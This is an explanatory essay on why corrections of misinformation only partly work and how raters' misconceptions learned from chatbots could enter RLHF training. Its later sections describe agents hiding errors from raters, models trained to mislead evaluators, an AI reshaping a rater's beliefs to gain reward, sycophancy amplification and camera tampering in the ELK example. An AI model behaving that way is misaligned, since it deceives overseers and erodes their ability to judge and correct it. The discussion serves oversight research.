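One explanation is that a correction can leave a person's account of what happened incomplete. Once told that there was no paint or gas in the closet, the reader no longer knows what caused the explosions and the toxic smoke, and may go back to blaming the paint and gas because they have no other explanation.

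Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this idea with 81 undergraduates. Some read a bare denial, while others also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The researchers counted how many of each student's answers relied on the paint and gas and how many relied on arson:

| What students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson |
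|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet from the start, then evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The bare denial made almost no difference, although 95 per cent of the students who read it could recall it. Students who were given another cause to replace the false one reasoned almost like those who had never read about the paint and gas. But they still mentioned the materials directly about as often as the other groups that had read about them, so they had not forgotten the false claim.

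In another of the 1993 experiments, some students read that a shop across the street from the warehouse sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most remembered this later, but they averaged only 1.13 answers that relied on such materials. Students who had read that the materials were in the closet, and then that they were not, averaged 3.40. Students relied more on the claim that explained what happened, even though it had been corrected.

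By the same logic, some of an AI's errors should be easier to correct than others. If an AI gives a student the wrong year for a drug trial, the student can replace the date without changing anything else they believe. But a student who learns a false definition of the p-value uses it to interpret every trial they read. If they are then told only that a p-value is *not* the probability that the null hypothesis is true, they are left without a way to interpret the results.

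A second explanation is that the false claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. A familiar cue can bring the false claim to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. A tired reviewer who sees "p = 0.03" might therefore think "3 per cent chance" before remembering why that is wrong.

However, several studies show that forgetting the correction can't fully explain the continued influence effect. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), for example, reports that the effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well. Telling participants about the effect in detail beforehand reduced it but did not remove it.

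Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found a similar effect with mock social media posts about fictional politicians. Some posts accused a candidate of misconduct, and a second post refuted the accusation. Participants rated these candidates lower than candidates nobody had accused, and still did two days later. The difference remained when the researchers counted only candidates whose posts participants later recognised correctly.

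The third explanation is that people draw conclusions from a false claim, and the correction doesn't mention those conclusions. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, had people read a news article about an invented case of fraud, and some then read a correction. Across two experiments with 692 people, the correction reversed belief in the fraud more than it reversed readers' inferences about the character of the person involved. Learning that someone did not commit a particular fraud does not prove that they are honest. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to affect attitudes even after an immediate correction.

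Most of this evidence is about accusations, and VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026) reports that negative falsehoods appear harder to correct than positive ones. A wrong definition in statistics doesn't carry the emotional charge of an accusation. But a student may have used it for months, dismissing one drug because its trial gave p = 0.40 and recommending another because its trial gave p = 0.03. A student who traced these conclusions back to the definition would reconsider them. But few people keep track of why they hold each belief, and the student may still believe the first drug is useless long after forgetting the p-value.

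### Corrections rarely make beliefs stronger

The continued influence effect means that a correction only partly works. A backfire effect would mean that the correction leaves people more convinced of the falsehood than they would have been without it.

Suppose students misread 20 per cent of p-values if they never saw the false definition, 60 per cent if they learned it and were never corrected, and 35 per cent if they learned it and then read a correction. The correction reduced the error rate by 25 percentage points. The corrected students still misread 15 points more than those who never saw the definition, and this difference is the continued influence. The correction would have backfired only if the corrected students had misread more than 60 per cent.

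Worry about backfire became prominent after a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In its best-known result, as Wood and Porter (2019) recount in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, American conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. This would be a worldview backfire, in which people defend a belief they care about. Wood and Porter themselves found little sign of it.

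A correction could also backfire through familiarity, because it usually has to repeat the false claim, and repetition makes claims feel truer, as the experiment with the sari and the kilt showed. In 2005, Skurnik and colleagues found that people increasingly misremembered health claims marked "false" as true once the labels were gone. If this were common, a notice telling users what an AI had got wrong might teach some of them the error.

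*Familiarity backfire effects* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of repetition and correction in five studies with 4,337 people. Participants saw false stories about companies, sometimes more than once and sometimes with a fact-checker's label. Repetition increased belief, but in no study by more than the correction reduced it. Labeling a story "false" worked better than labeling it "disputed". People's opinions of the companies recovered only partly, which fits the idea that people keep their conclusions after they stop believing the claims behind them.

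Some apparent backfires may also be measurement error. If people give different answers when asked the same question twice, some will seem more convinced of a false belief after a correction just by chance. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, link apparent backfires to such unreliable questions. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* concludes that backfire happens only occasionally and that fear of it is no reason to withhold a correction. The idea of backfire has still spread beyond psychology, and 69 per cent of the 301 managers surveyed by Nibat and colleagues had heard of it.

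### Falsehoods that came from an AI

The most encouraging results on AI-made falsehoods come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first study, with 1,092 participants and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points.

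The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a chatbot rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. Among participants who had talked to the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4 after the correction. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, reached 99 per cent after the chatbot supplied invented evidence, and ended at 10 per cent.

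The false conversation may still have affected people's beliefs, even though they ended up believing the theory less than they did at the start. The second chatbot gave them accurate information they hadn't had at the beginning, and it might have lowered their belief further without the earlier deception. Participants whose chatbot argued against the theory from the start reduced their belief by 12.1 points in the first study and 12.9 in the second. Those who were misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they started.

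The difference of 6 to 10 points may be continued influence, or it may have arisen because the correcting chatbot rebutted particular claims instead of making the whole case against the theory. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a group that had only the correcting conversation, which the experiments did not include.

Correcting individual claims may also miss part of an error. In the first study, only about a quarter of the chatbot's checkable claims in favour of a theory were clearly false. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for the theories using only accurate information, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average. An AI could likewise mislead a student using only true statements. If it says that p = 0.03 is small and that small p-values count against the null hypothesis, the student may wrongly conclude that the null hypothesis has a 3 per cent chance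 of being true.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) compared correcting a falsehood with making people distrust its source (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). In two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total, participants read a misleading article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven related statements. The article influenced them about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

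In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and invent facts. This warning made them trust AI less, but the article influenced them just as much as it influenced participants who weren't warned. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect either.

In the second experiment, the researchers added fabricated statistics and experts to the article and also tested a correction. After reading the article, some participants read 77 words explaining that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarising the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer warning about AI, given before the article, reduced it by 0.25, which could have been chance. The difference between the two reductions could also have been chance, so the experiment doesn't show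 that correcting the content works better than discrediting the source. Only participants who received both the warning and the correction gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the misleading article, and even for this group the evidence that no influence remained was weak.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to distrust AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. Similarly, novice overseers who are warned that some of what they learned from an AI is false would need to know the subject to work out which parts. Information about the subject may help more, even when given before people encounter the falsehood. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of 24 publications on AI-made misinformation, in which accurate information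 given in advance was the most consistently effective countermeasure. The effects of labelling content varied widely.

Researchers have not shown that beliefs people acquire from an AI are harder to correct than beliefs from other sources. Spearing and colleagues compared AI and human bylines only when measuring the article's initial influence, and they tested their correction only on the version attributed to ChatGPT. Costello and colleagues did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader. Researchers could test the question directly by giving people the same false explanation from an AI, a textbook or a teacher, correcting everyone in the same way, and examining their reasoning some weeks later.

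False beliefs picked up from a chatbot could be harder or easier to correct than those from other sources. In research on other kinds of misinformation, corrections tend to work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people heard it repeatedly, or when the correction came late. All three could apply to someone who has studied with a chatbot for a year. But most users have heard that chatbots make mistakes, which may make a correction easier to accept than one that contradicts a respected teacher.

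### How long a correction lasts

Both of those studies measured the effect of a correction within minutes. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed people for longer, in two experiments with 6,983 participants in total. According to *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the first experiment used real claims about American politicians that the website PolitiFact had checked. Fact-checks changed people's beliefs at once, but most of the change was gone when the researchers asked about the claims again two weeks later. The researchers also found no lasting belief echoes of the kind Thorson had reported.

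The second experiment corrected two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and one about Kamala Harris's position on police funding. The fact-checks' effect weakened after five to seven days. Participants who later received short reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, without seeing the full fact-check again, were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that the correction no longer came readily to mind, though people had not necessarily forgotten it.

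The results of another set of experiments, by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, are less certain than people who cite them may realise. The researchers followed 17,629 people during the 2020 American election and originally reported that 66 per cent of a fact-check's effect remained after a week and 50 per cent after more than two weeks. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers the first figure to 49 per cent and withdraws the claim that any effect was still detectable after two weeks. The new estimate for the later figure is 34 per cent, with a plausible range from below zero to 76 per cent. One of the six corrections kept almost all of its effect, but the other five had no detectable effect by then.

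These percentages compare people who saw a fact-check with people who did not. The gap between them can close because corrected people drift back towards the falsehood, which Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) call belief regression, or because uncorrected people stop believing it for other reasons. The measured effect of a fact-check can therefore fade even when the people who saw it have not returned to the false belief.

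Some corrections last longer than this. *Do Corrective Effects Last*, an experiment on beliefs about immigration, found effects up to four weeks later, and the effects lasted longer when people saw the correct information repeatedly. In a 2024 study, Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a chatbot that argued against people's conspiracy theories reduced their belief in them for at least two months.

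### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from when researchers tested people. Costello and colleagues found a complete reversal immediately after the correction. Chae and colleagues also saw beliefs change at once, and found the fading only because they asked again later. How soon the correction itself arrives may matter less, at least over short periods. In the warehouse experiments, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that students who read the correction straight after the false claim drew as many false inferences as those who read it later in the story. That delay was only a few messages long, so the result is weak evidence about a student who learns of an AI's error after a year.

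A correction's specificity probably matters too. The chatbot in the conspiracy study answered every false claim the participant had heard and could respond to their questions. Spearing and colleagues' short text did not address all seven of the article's misleading arguments, which they suggest is one reason for its modest effect. Even a precise correction can leave an event unexplained. The 1993 denial was very clear about the closet but offered no other cause for the fire.

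The experiments also measured different things. Costello and colleagues asked people how strongly they believed the theory itself, which a correction addresses most directly. The warehouse experiments tested people's inferences with questions that didn't mention the false claim. Van Huijstee and colleagues argue in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2026) that misinformation research pays too much attention to whether people think a claim is accurate and too little to the attitudes and intentions it leaves behind. Similarly, an overseer's ability to judge a new answer correctly matters more than their ability to say that the old definition was wrong.

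Finally, the studies differed greatly in how long participants had held their false beliefs. Students had believed for only a few minutes that the closet was full of paint when they read that it had been empty. The political claims in the fact-checking studies were already in circulation, so participants could have heard them before and could hear them again. A person who has used a belief many times has drawn more conclusions from it and has more occasions to recall it.

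Novice overseers may face a combination of conditions less favourable to correction. They may have used an AI's false definition for months before seeing only a general notice about errors, and the definition's effect may not show until they next judge an answer. No experiment has tested that combination. The argument's fourth premise is that beliefs learned from an AI partly survive correction. Research supports this for falsehoods in general, especially when it measures reasoning, but it is still an inference for misconceptions that came from an AI.

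### Errors that people are sure of

People are often more likely to correct a mistaken belief about a simple fact if they were confident in it. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe had people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer and then see the correct one. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been sure of than their wrong guesses. Psychologists call this hypercorrection.

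Surprise is one likely reason. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will pay attention on learning that it is Canberra, while someone who was guessing may hardly notice. Another likely reason is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, so the right answer is already half familiar and they can connect it to other things they know. This second reason may not apply to beginners who became confident after a few examples, like the people diagnosing zombie diseases. They would be surprised by the correction but have little knowledge to connect it to.

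The advantage can also wear off. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh (2011) tested people on science questions, some immediately and others a week later. After a week, confident errors were still the most likely to have been corrected. But people who had forgotten the right answer by then were more likely to go back to their original error if they had been sure of it than if they had guessed.

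Metcalfe and Miele (2014) found that testing people on the right answer soon after the correction improved their later performance and stopped the confident errors from returning. Taking such a test is harder than reading a reminder because people have to produce the answer themselves.

Hypercorrection conflicts with the continued influence effect less than it seems to. Feedback in the hypercorrection experiments gave participants a correct answer to replace the wrong one, and the later test repeated the same question. Participants didn't have to rebuild a chain of reasoning around the new answer. A student who confidently gives the wrong definition of a p-value might learn the right one just as quickly and still misread p = 0.40 in the next trial report.

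### A refutation of the p-value claim

A full refutation of the student's misconception might read as follows:

A p-value is how often a trial would show a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. Because the calculation assumes that the drug does nothing, it can't show how likely that assumption is. That also depends on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and on the power of their studies, which is the chance of getting a significant result when a drug works. Suppose 1,000 studies each test a different drug, with a significance threshold of 0.05 and 80 per cent power. If half of the drugs do nothing, 25 of those 500 will give significant results by chance, as will 400 of the 500 that work, so about 6 per cent of the significant results come from drugs that do nothing. If 900 of the drugs do nothing, they will give 45 significant results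 and the 100 that work will give 80, so the share rises to 36 per cent with the same threshold and power. Someone who has been reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true therefore needs to look again at anything they decided on that basis, since p = 0.40 does not mean a 40 per cent chance that the drug does nothing, and p = 0.03 does not mean a 97 per cent chance that it works.

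Research on backfire suggests that repeating the false claim plainly at the beginning is safe. The calculation is meant to fill the gap the correction leaves. Students who read p-values as the probability of a hypothesis wanted to know that probability, and the example shows them what else they would need to estimate it. The last paragraph deals with conclusions that students might otherwise keep after giving up the definition behind them.

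Even a careful refutation can introduce a new error. When half of the drugs do nothing, 6 per cent of all results below p = 0.05 come from those drugs. A student might conclude that a drug with p = 0.03 therefore has a 6 per cent chance of doing nothing. However, many results below 0.05 are far lower than 0.05, and a result of exactly 0.03 is weaker evidence than most of them.

If a drug does nothing, every p-value is equally likely. If it works and the study has 80 per cent power, a value very close to 0.03 is about 4.3 times as likely as it would be for a useless drug (assuming a standard two-sided test and effects of equal size). The chance that the drug does nothing is therefore

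1 / (1 + 4.3) ≈ 19 per cent if half of the drugs do nothing

9 / (9 + 4.3) ≈ 68 per cent if nine in ten do nothing

This probably belongs in a second lesson, since a beginner has enough to take in from the first. A teacher could check whether the first lesson worked by asking the student what p = 0.40 shows about a drug, once after the student reads the refutation and again a week later. Students who can only recite the new definition will probably get that question wrong.

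## When the overseer's false beliefs train the model

A paid rater may learn from a chatbot that p = 0.03 means a 3 per cent chance that the null hypothesis is true, and later have to compare two answers about a drug trial. If the rater still believes this, they will probably prefer the answer that repeats it. One such rating among thousands hardly matters, but raters who share a misconception will make the same choice every time. The argument's fifth premise is that developers then train that misconception into the model.

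### From a shared misconception to a trained model

Suppose a model can explain p = 0.03 in two ways, one false and one correct, and a share *b* of raters prefer the false one. The standard reward model will give the two answers scores that differ by

gap = r(false) − r(correct) = ln(b / (1 − b))

The gap is negative if most raters prefer the correct answer and positive if most prefer the false one.

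The last step of training raises the model's average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let *q* be the probability that the trained model gives the false answer, *q₀* the same probability for the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. With the usual penalty, training maximises

q × gap − β × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The expression in square brackets is zero when *q* equals *q₀* and grows as they move apart. At the maximum, a tiny change in *q* makes no difference to the total, which gives

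ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + gap/β

In other words, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by (b/(1 − b))^(1/β). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the general form of this result, which covers any number of answers. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.)

With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the false answer one time in five, the odds of a false answer start at 1 to 4. If 30 per cent of raters prefer the false answer, training multiplies those odds by (0.3/0.7)^10, or about 0.0002. The trained model then gives the false answer about once in 19,000 replies.

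Now suppose that the model's own explanations first convert 40 per cent of the other raters. The share who prefer the false answer becomes 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.58. Training multiplies the odds by (0.58/0.42)^10, or about 25, and the model now gives the false answer about 86 per cent of the time. Other values of *b* show how much depends on the majority:

| Raters who prefer the false answer | How often the trained model gives it |
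|---|---|
| 30% | 0.005% |
| 45% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% (no change) |
| 55% | 65% |
| 58% | 86% |
| 70% | 99.9% |

The trained model ends up more one-sided than its raters. The break-even point is a conversion rate of about 29 per cent, at which *b* is one half. If the explanations convert fewer raters than that, training still makes the model more accurate.

This is an idealised illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that:

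- the model has only two possible answers, and enough raters compare them for the reward model to learn *b* exactly;
- raters choose the answer they believe, whatever its length or style;
- ratings of other questions don't affect the scores on this one;
- training reaches the exact maximum;
- developers don't filter the ratings or add other kinds of feedback.

The result also depends on the penalty and the starting point. With β = 1, a 58 per cent majority would raise the false answer only from 20 to 26 per cent of replies. If the starting model gave the false answer once in 1,000 replies, the same majority with β = 0.1 would raise it to about 2.5 per cent. Shapira and colleagues say more generally that training hardly amplifies a bias on questions where the starting model is already confident.

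The 40 per cent conversion rate needs explaining, because a rater who had asked this starting model once would probably have got the correct definition. Raters might have asked it many times or learned from an earlier, worse model. The rating task itself could also convert them, since it shows them the false explanation however rarely the model would produce it. The belief would then need to last only until they chose an answer. But the task also shows them the correct answer, which a student alone with a chatbot may never see. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, most people chose the wrong answer on questions the model had got wrong, so a majority of raters could be mistaken, at least when the AI argues only one side.

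### A few convincing errors can be enough

Even if most raters usually reject the false answer, training can favour it when some versions are unusually persuasive. Suppose 19 in 20 of the false explanations each persuade 27 per cent of raters, and the remaining one in 20 persuades 73 per cent. On average, 29 per cent of raters prefer the false answer, almost the same share as in the example where the false answer vanished.

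Compared with the correct answer, the ordinary false explanations score about −1 and the persuasive ones about +1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a persuasive one relative to the correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000. The persuasive explanations start out rare but become the usual answer, and the trained model gives a false answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen whenever a few bad answers score very highly and training pushes strongly for higher scores. A reward model that gave the same scores to persuasive and ordinary false explanations would not produce this effect.

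They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a belief the user has expressed. In their computational experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and training then changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. A sycophantic model repeats a misconception to users who already hold it, but a model that has learned its raters' misconception would also repeat it to users with no view, including students asking about p-values for the first time.

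Developers might be able to find some of these biases in the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a related problem, in which changes in the raters' state affect their preferences. An audit for misconceptions would be harder, because raters who share a misconception agree with each other and so look reliable.

### Answering as the rater would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general problem with training on human judgement. In its example, an AI runs a building's security equipment to protect a diamond. People can't follow the AI's more complicated plans, so they judge each plan by the camera footage the AI predicts. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe. But to predict the footage correctly, the AI must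 have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to train it to report what it has represented.

An obvious method is to train the AI to answer questions about simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it will answer truthfully about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different systems would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the AI's own picture of the situation into words. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. As long as people judge the simple cases correctly, the two systems give identical answers on those cases and differ only on the hard ones, where people most need the truth.

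If people make mistakes in the simple cases too, training favours the simulator. Suppose raters label 1,000 answers about statistics and get 20 wrong. A perfect simulator will match every label, while the direct translator will disagree with the 20 wrong ones. Slips would add little to the simulator's advantage, because they are hard to predict. Misconceptions are much easier to learn, because they produce the same wrong answer each time.

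This is a thought experiment about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which of the two systems training would produce, and they find it plausible that a model would more naturally answer by direct translation. They wanted a training method that would be reliable even if direct translation isn't more natural.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats some of this reasoning mathematically, for raters who see only part of an AI's work. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. When an installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. Without a message, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the clean log, and training will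 then produce an agent that hides its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the agent's work by more than they would if it behaved as well as possible, and the agent scores higher as a result. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, it might fill the log with details the rater would rather not read. They prove that if training settles on behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't, that behaviour must involve at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

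They also tested a remedy that gives the learning algorithm the rater's beliefs on seeing each log. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. The adjusted version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Sometimes the rater's choices don't contain enough information to recover what they want, even when the algorithm is given their exact beliefs.

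Novice overseers can have all the evidence in front of them and still misjudge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to such people, such as someone who can read an entire mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. They cite an experiment in which evaluators thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this illusion could treat the evaluators' approval as a reason to reward real grasping. Lang and Forré suggest that AI models might eventually estimate what evaluators believe, but they have not tested the idea on people.

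For p-values, the method would treat a vote for the false definition as a mistaken person's attempt to choose the accurate answer. But a developer who knows the definition is false can just correct the label. The method would be more useful if developers understood how people tend to go wrong in a subject but didn't know the right answer to every question.

### When the AI changes the person who judges it

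The models described so far treat the rater's beliefs as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI can change the person who scores it. They represent the person by a "cognitive state" that includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter this state.

In the main example used by Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores every later one at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it can act for at least three steps. Using only his original scores would avoid this, but if developers first measured his preferences after he had become a believer, the AI would learn to keep him one. Collecting new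 ratings might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI may do almost nothing.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which version of Bob should be the judge. This is easier for factual questions, since someone who understands p-values judges explanations of them better than the same person with a misconception would. But developers still need a way to find out which raters understand the subject.

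An AI would have an incentive to teach raters errors only if it gained from their later ratings. When developers score each reply separately, the model gains nothing from what a rater believes later, though it can still gain from persuading the rater within that reply. Misconceptions that raters picked up earlier are therefore more likely to be accidental. The calculation in which 40 per cent of raters adopt the false belief doesn't depend on the model having an incentive to mislead them.

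### An experiment on real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that preference training could make wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained small models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their answers, including more of the wrong ones. When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers, the models improved and misled people far less often.

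Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the story questions scored answers without seeing the story. The model being trained saw the story, but the software cut it so short that in about 87 per cent of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward a convincing argument but was unlikely to reward an answer for being true.

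Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with complete stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything.

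The original result is therefore weak evidence about well-run preference training. It may be more relevant to judges who can't tell whether an answer is true, since a reward model without the story can judge only the argument, much like a novice with no independent knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model being trained usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

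Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by paid annotators, whom developers can select and instruct. User feedback is more worrying when the overseers are novices, because the people who click the thumbs-up button are often the ones the AI has been teaching.

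### A loop with many users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when an AI and its users learn from each other. Each person makes repeated, imperfect observations of an unknown quantity. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own observations. People treat the report as independent evidence even though it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence again each round.

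Let *n* be the number of people, *x* the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and *y* the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually learns the truth if

n × x × y ≤ 1

Above that threshold, confidence grows too quickly for new observations to correct mistaken beliefs, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

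The threshold is harder to reach if the AI gives each person less weight as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge people tend to do with large groups. If the users' combined weight is 1, *n* × *x* is 1 and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. That may be unusual for experts, but it is quite likely for novices.

In simulations, the researchers had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on four debates taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. These copies repeatedly consulted another copy, which summarised the group's views while presenting itself as an authority. Opinions converged on an extreme position in all four debates. But language models are not people, and none of the debates had an answer that the researchers could mark as false.

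Qiu and colleagues also measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages across about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each time the service switched to a new version of a model, though some other measures gave unclear results. Among the most active users, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

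The researchers call this early evidence and are not certain why diversity fell after the switches. Lower diversity doesn't necessarily mean more error, since diversity also falls when everyone learns the correct definition of a p-value. The researchers also note that their model leaves out some forces, including fact-checking and the abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

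### Expert raters, automatic checks and AI feedback

The most direct way for developers to keep raters' misconceptions out of a model is to hire experts. In the worked example, 58 per cent of raters preferred the false answer. Suppose only 5 per cent of experts would. If experts replaced a randomly chosen quarter of the raters, the share preferring the false answer would fall to about 45 per cent, and the trained model would give the false answer about 3 per cent of the time instead of 86 per cent. The developer wouldn't need to know which questions the novices were getting wrong.

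Expert ratings work best in subjects where experts agree and developers can pay for enough of their time. Wen and colleagues regard judgments by experts with no time limit as the most reliable standard, but too expensive for large-scale training. Qualifications don't guarantee understanding, since the surveys found that some researchers and statistics teachers misread p-values. A developer would do better to test raters on the points they will judge than to rely on their degrees.

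Automatic checks, such as tests for code or programs that verify formal proofs, remove the rater's beliefs from the reward. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the fault lies in the check's specification.

These checks cover only part of what people learn from an AI. A program can confirm that a trial's p-value is 0.03, but it can't easily judge an explanation of what that means. A model could be rewarded for correct calculations while its explanations stayed wrong, and students learn from the explanations. Developers can turn some conceptual points into multiple-choice questions, but someone who understands the subject has to write the answer key.

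AI feedback works best when models already know more than the raters, as in the worked example. The starting model gave the correct answer four times out of five. If a developer asked it the question 11 times and took the most common answer, that answer would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. It would be a much better label than a vote among the raters, 58 per cent of whom were mistaken.

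It would fail on any question that the model usually gets wrong. An AI judge from the same developer may share the error, particularly if it was trained on similar ratings, and human raters who learned from that family of models will agree with the judge. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that they were right.

Overseers' false beliefs are most likely to affect training on questions that have a correct answer no program can check, an attractive wrong answer and few qualified raters. Questions about interpreting statistics are one example, and questions about applying law or medical evidence to a particular case are often similar. Models may already be reliable on well-known misconceptions, which textbooks discuss at length, so the danger is probably greater in specialised subjects where fewer people have written down the correction.

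### Which links have evidence

The evidence for the loop is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An AI's wrong answer sways the person checking it | Experiments with people, mostly using older models |
| The person still holds the error when they rate answers later | Copied habits within one session and false memories after a week, but no direct test of misconceptions |
| Biases that raters share enter the reward model | Mathematical results and experiments on sycophancy |
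| Training strengthens what the reward model favours | Proofs for idealised training and computational experiments |
| Errors that raters learned from an AI make a later model worse | No direct test |
| The later model spreads the errors to people who rate the next one | Simulations about opinions, and usage data that have other possible explanations |

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with happy and sad faces comes closest to testing the whole chain, but the researchers did not use the second group's judgements to train another AI. Errors can also reach later models through published text, without involving raters, so the effect of ratings would be hard to isolate in a commercial system.

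To test the missing link in a small experiment, researchers could randomly assign people who know nothing about a harmless subject to learn it from an accurate AI or from one with a few planted errors. A month later, both groups would say which answers on that subject they prefer, and the researchers would train one copy of a model on each group's preferences. If the two copies made the planted errors equally often, that would be evidence against the fifth premise's claim about training, at least for lessons and delays of that length.

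## Oversight methods for judges who know less

Developers can't have an expert make every rating, so they need ways to get reliable verdicts from people who know less than the AI. Philosophers have an older version of this problem, in which a layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can tell if another is really a doctor or only pretending.

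*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Most proposals for overseeing AI are meant to make one of these more useful to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

### What a layperson can judge

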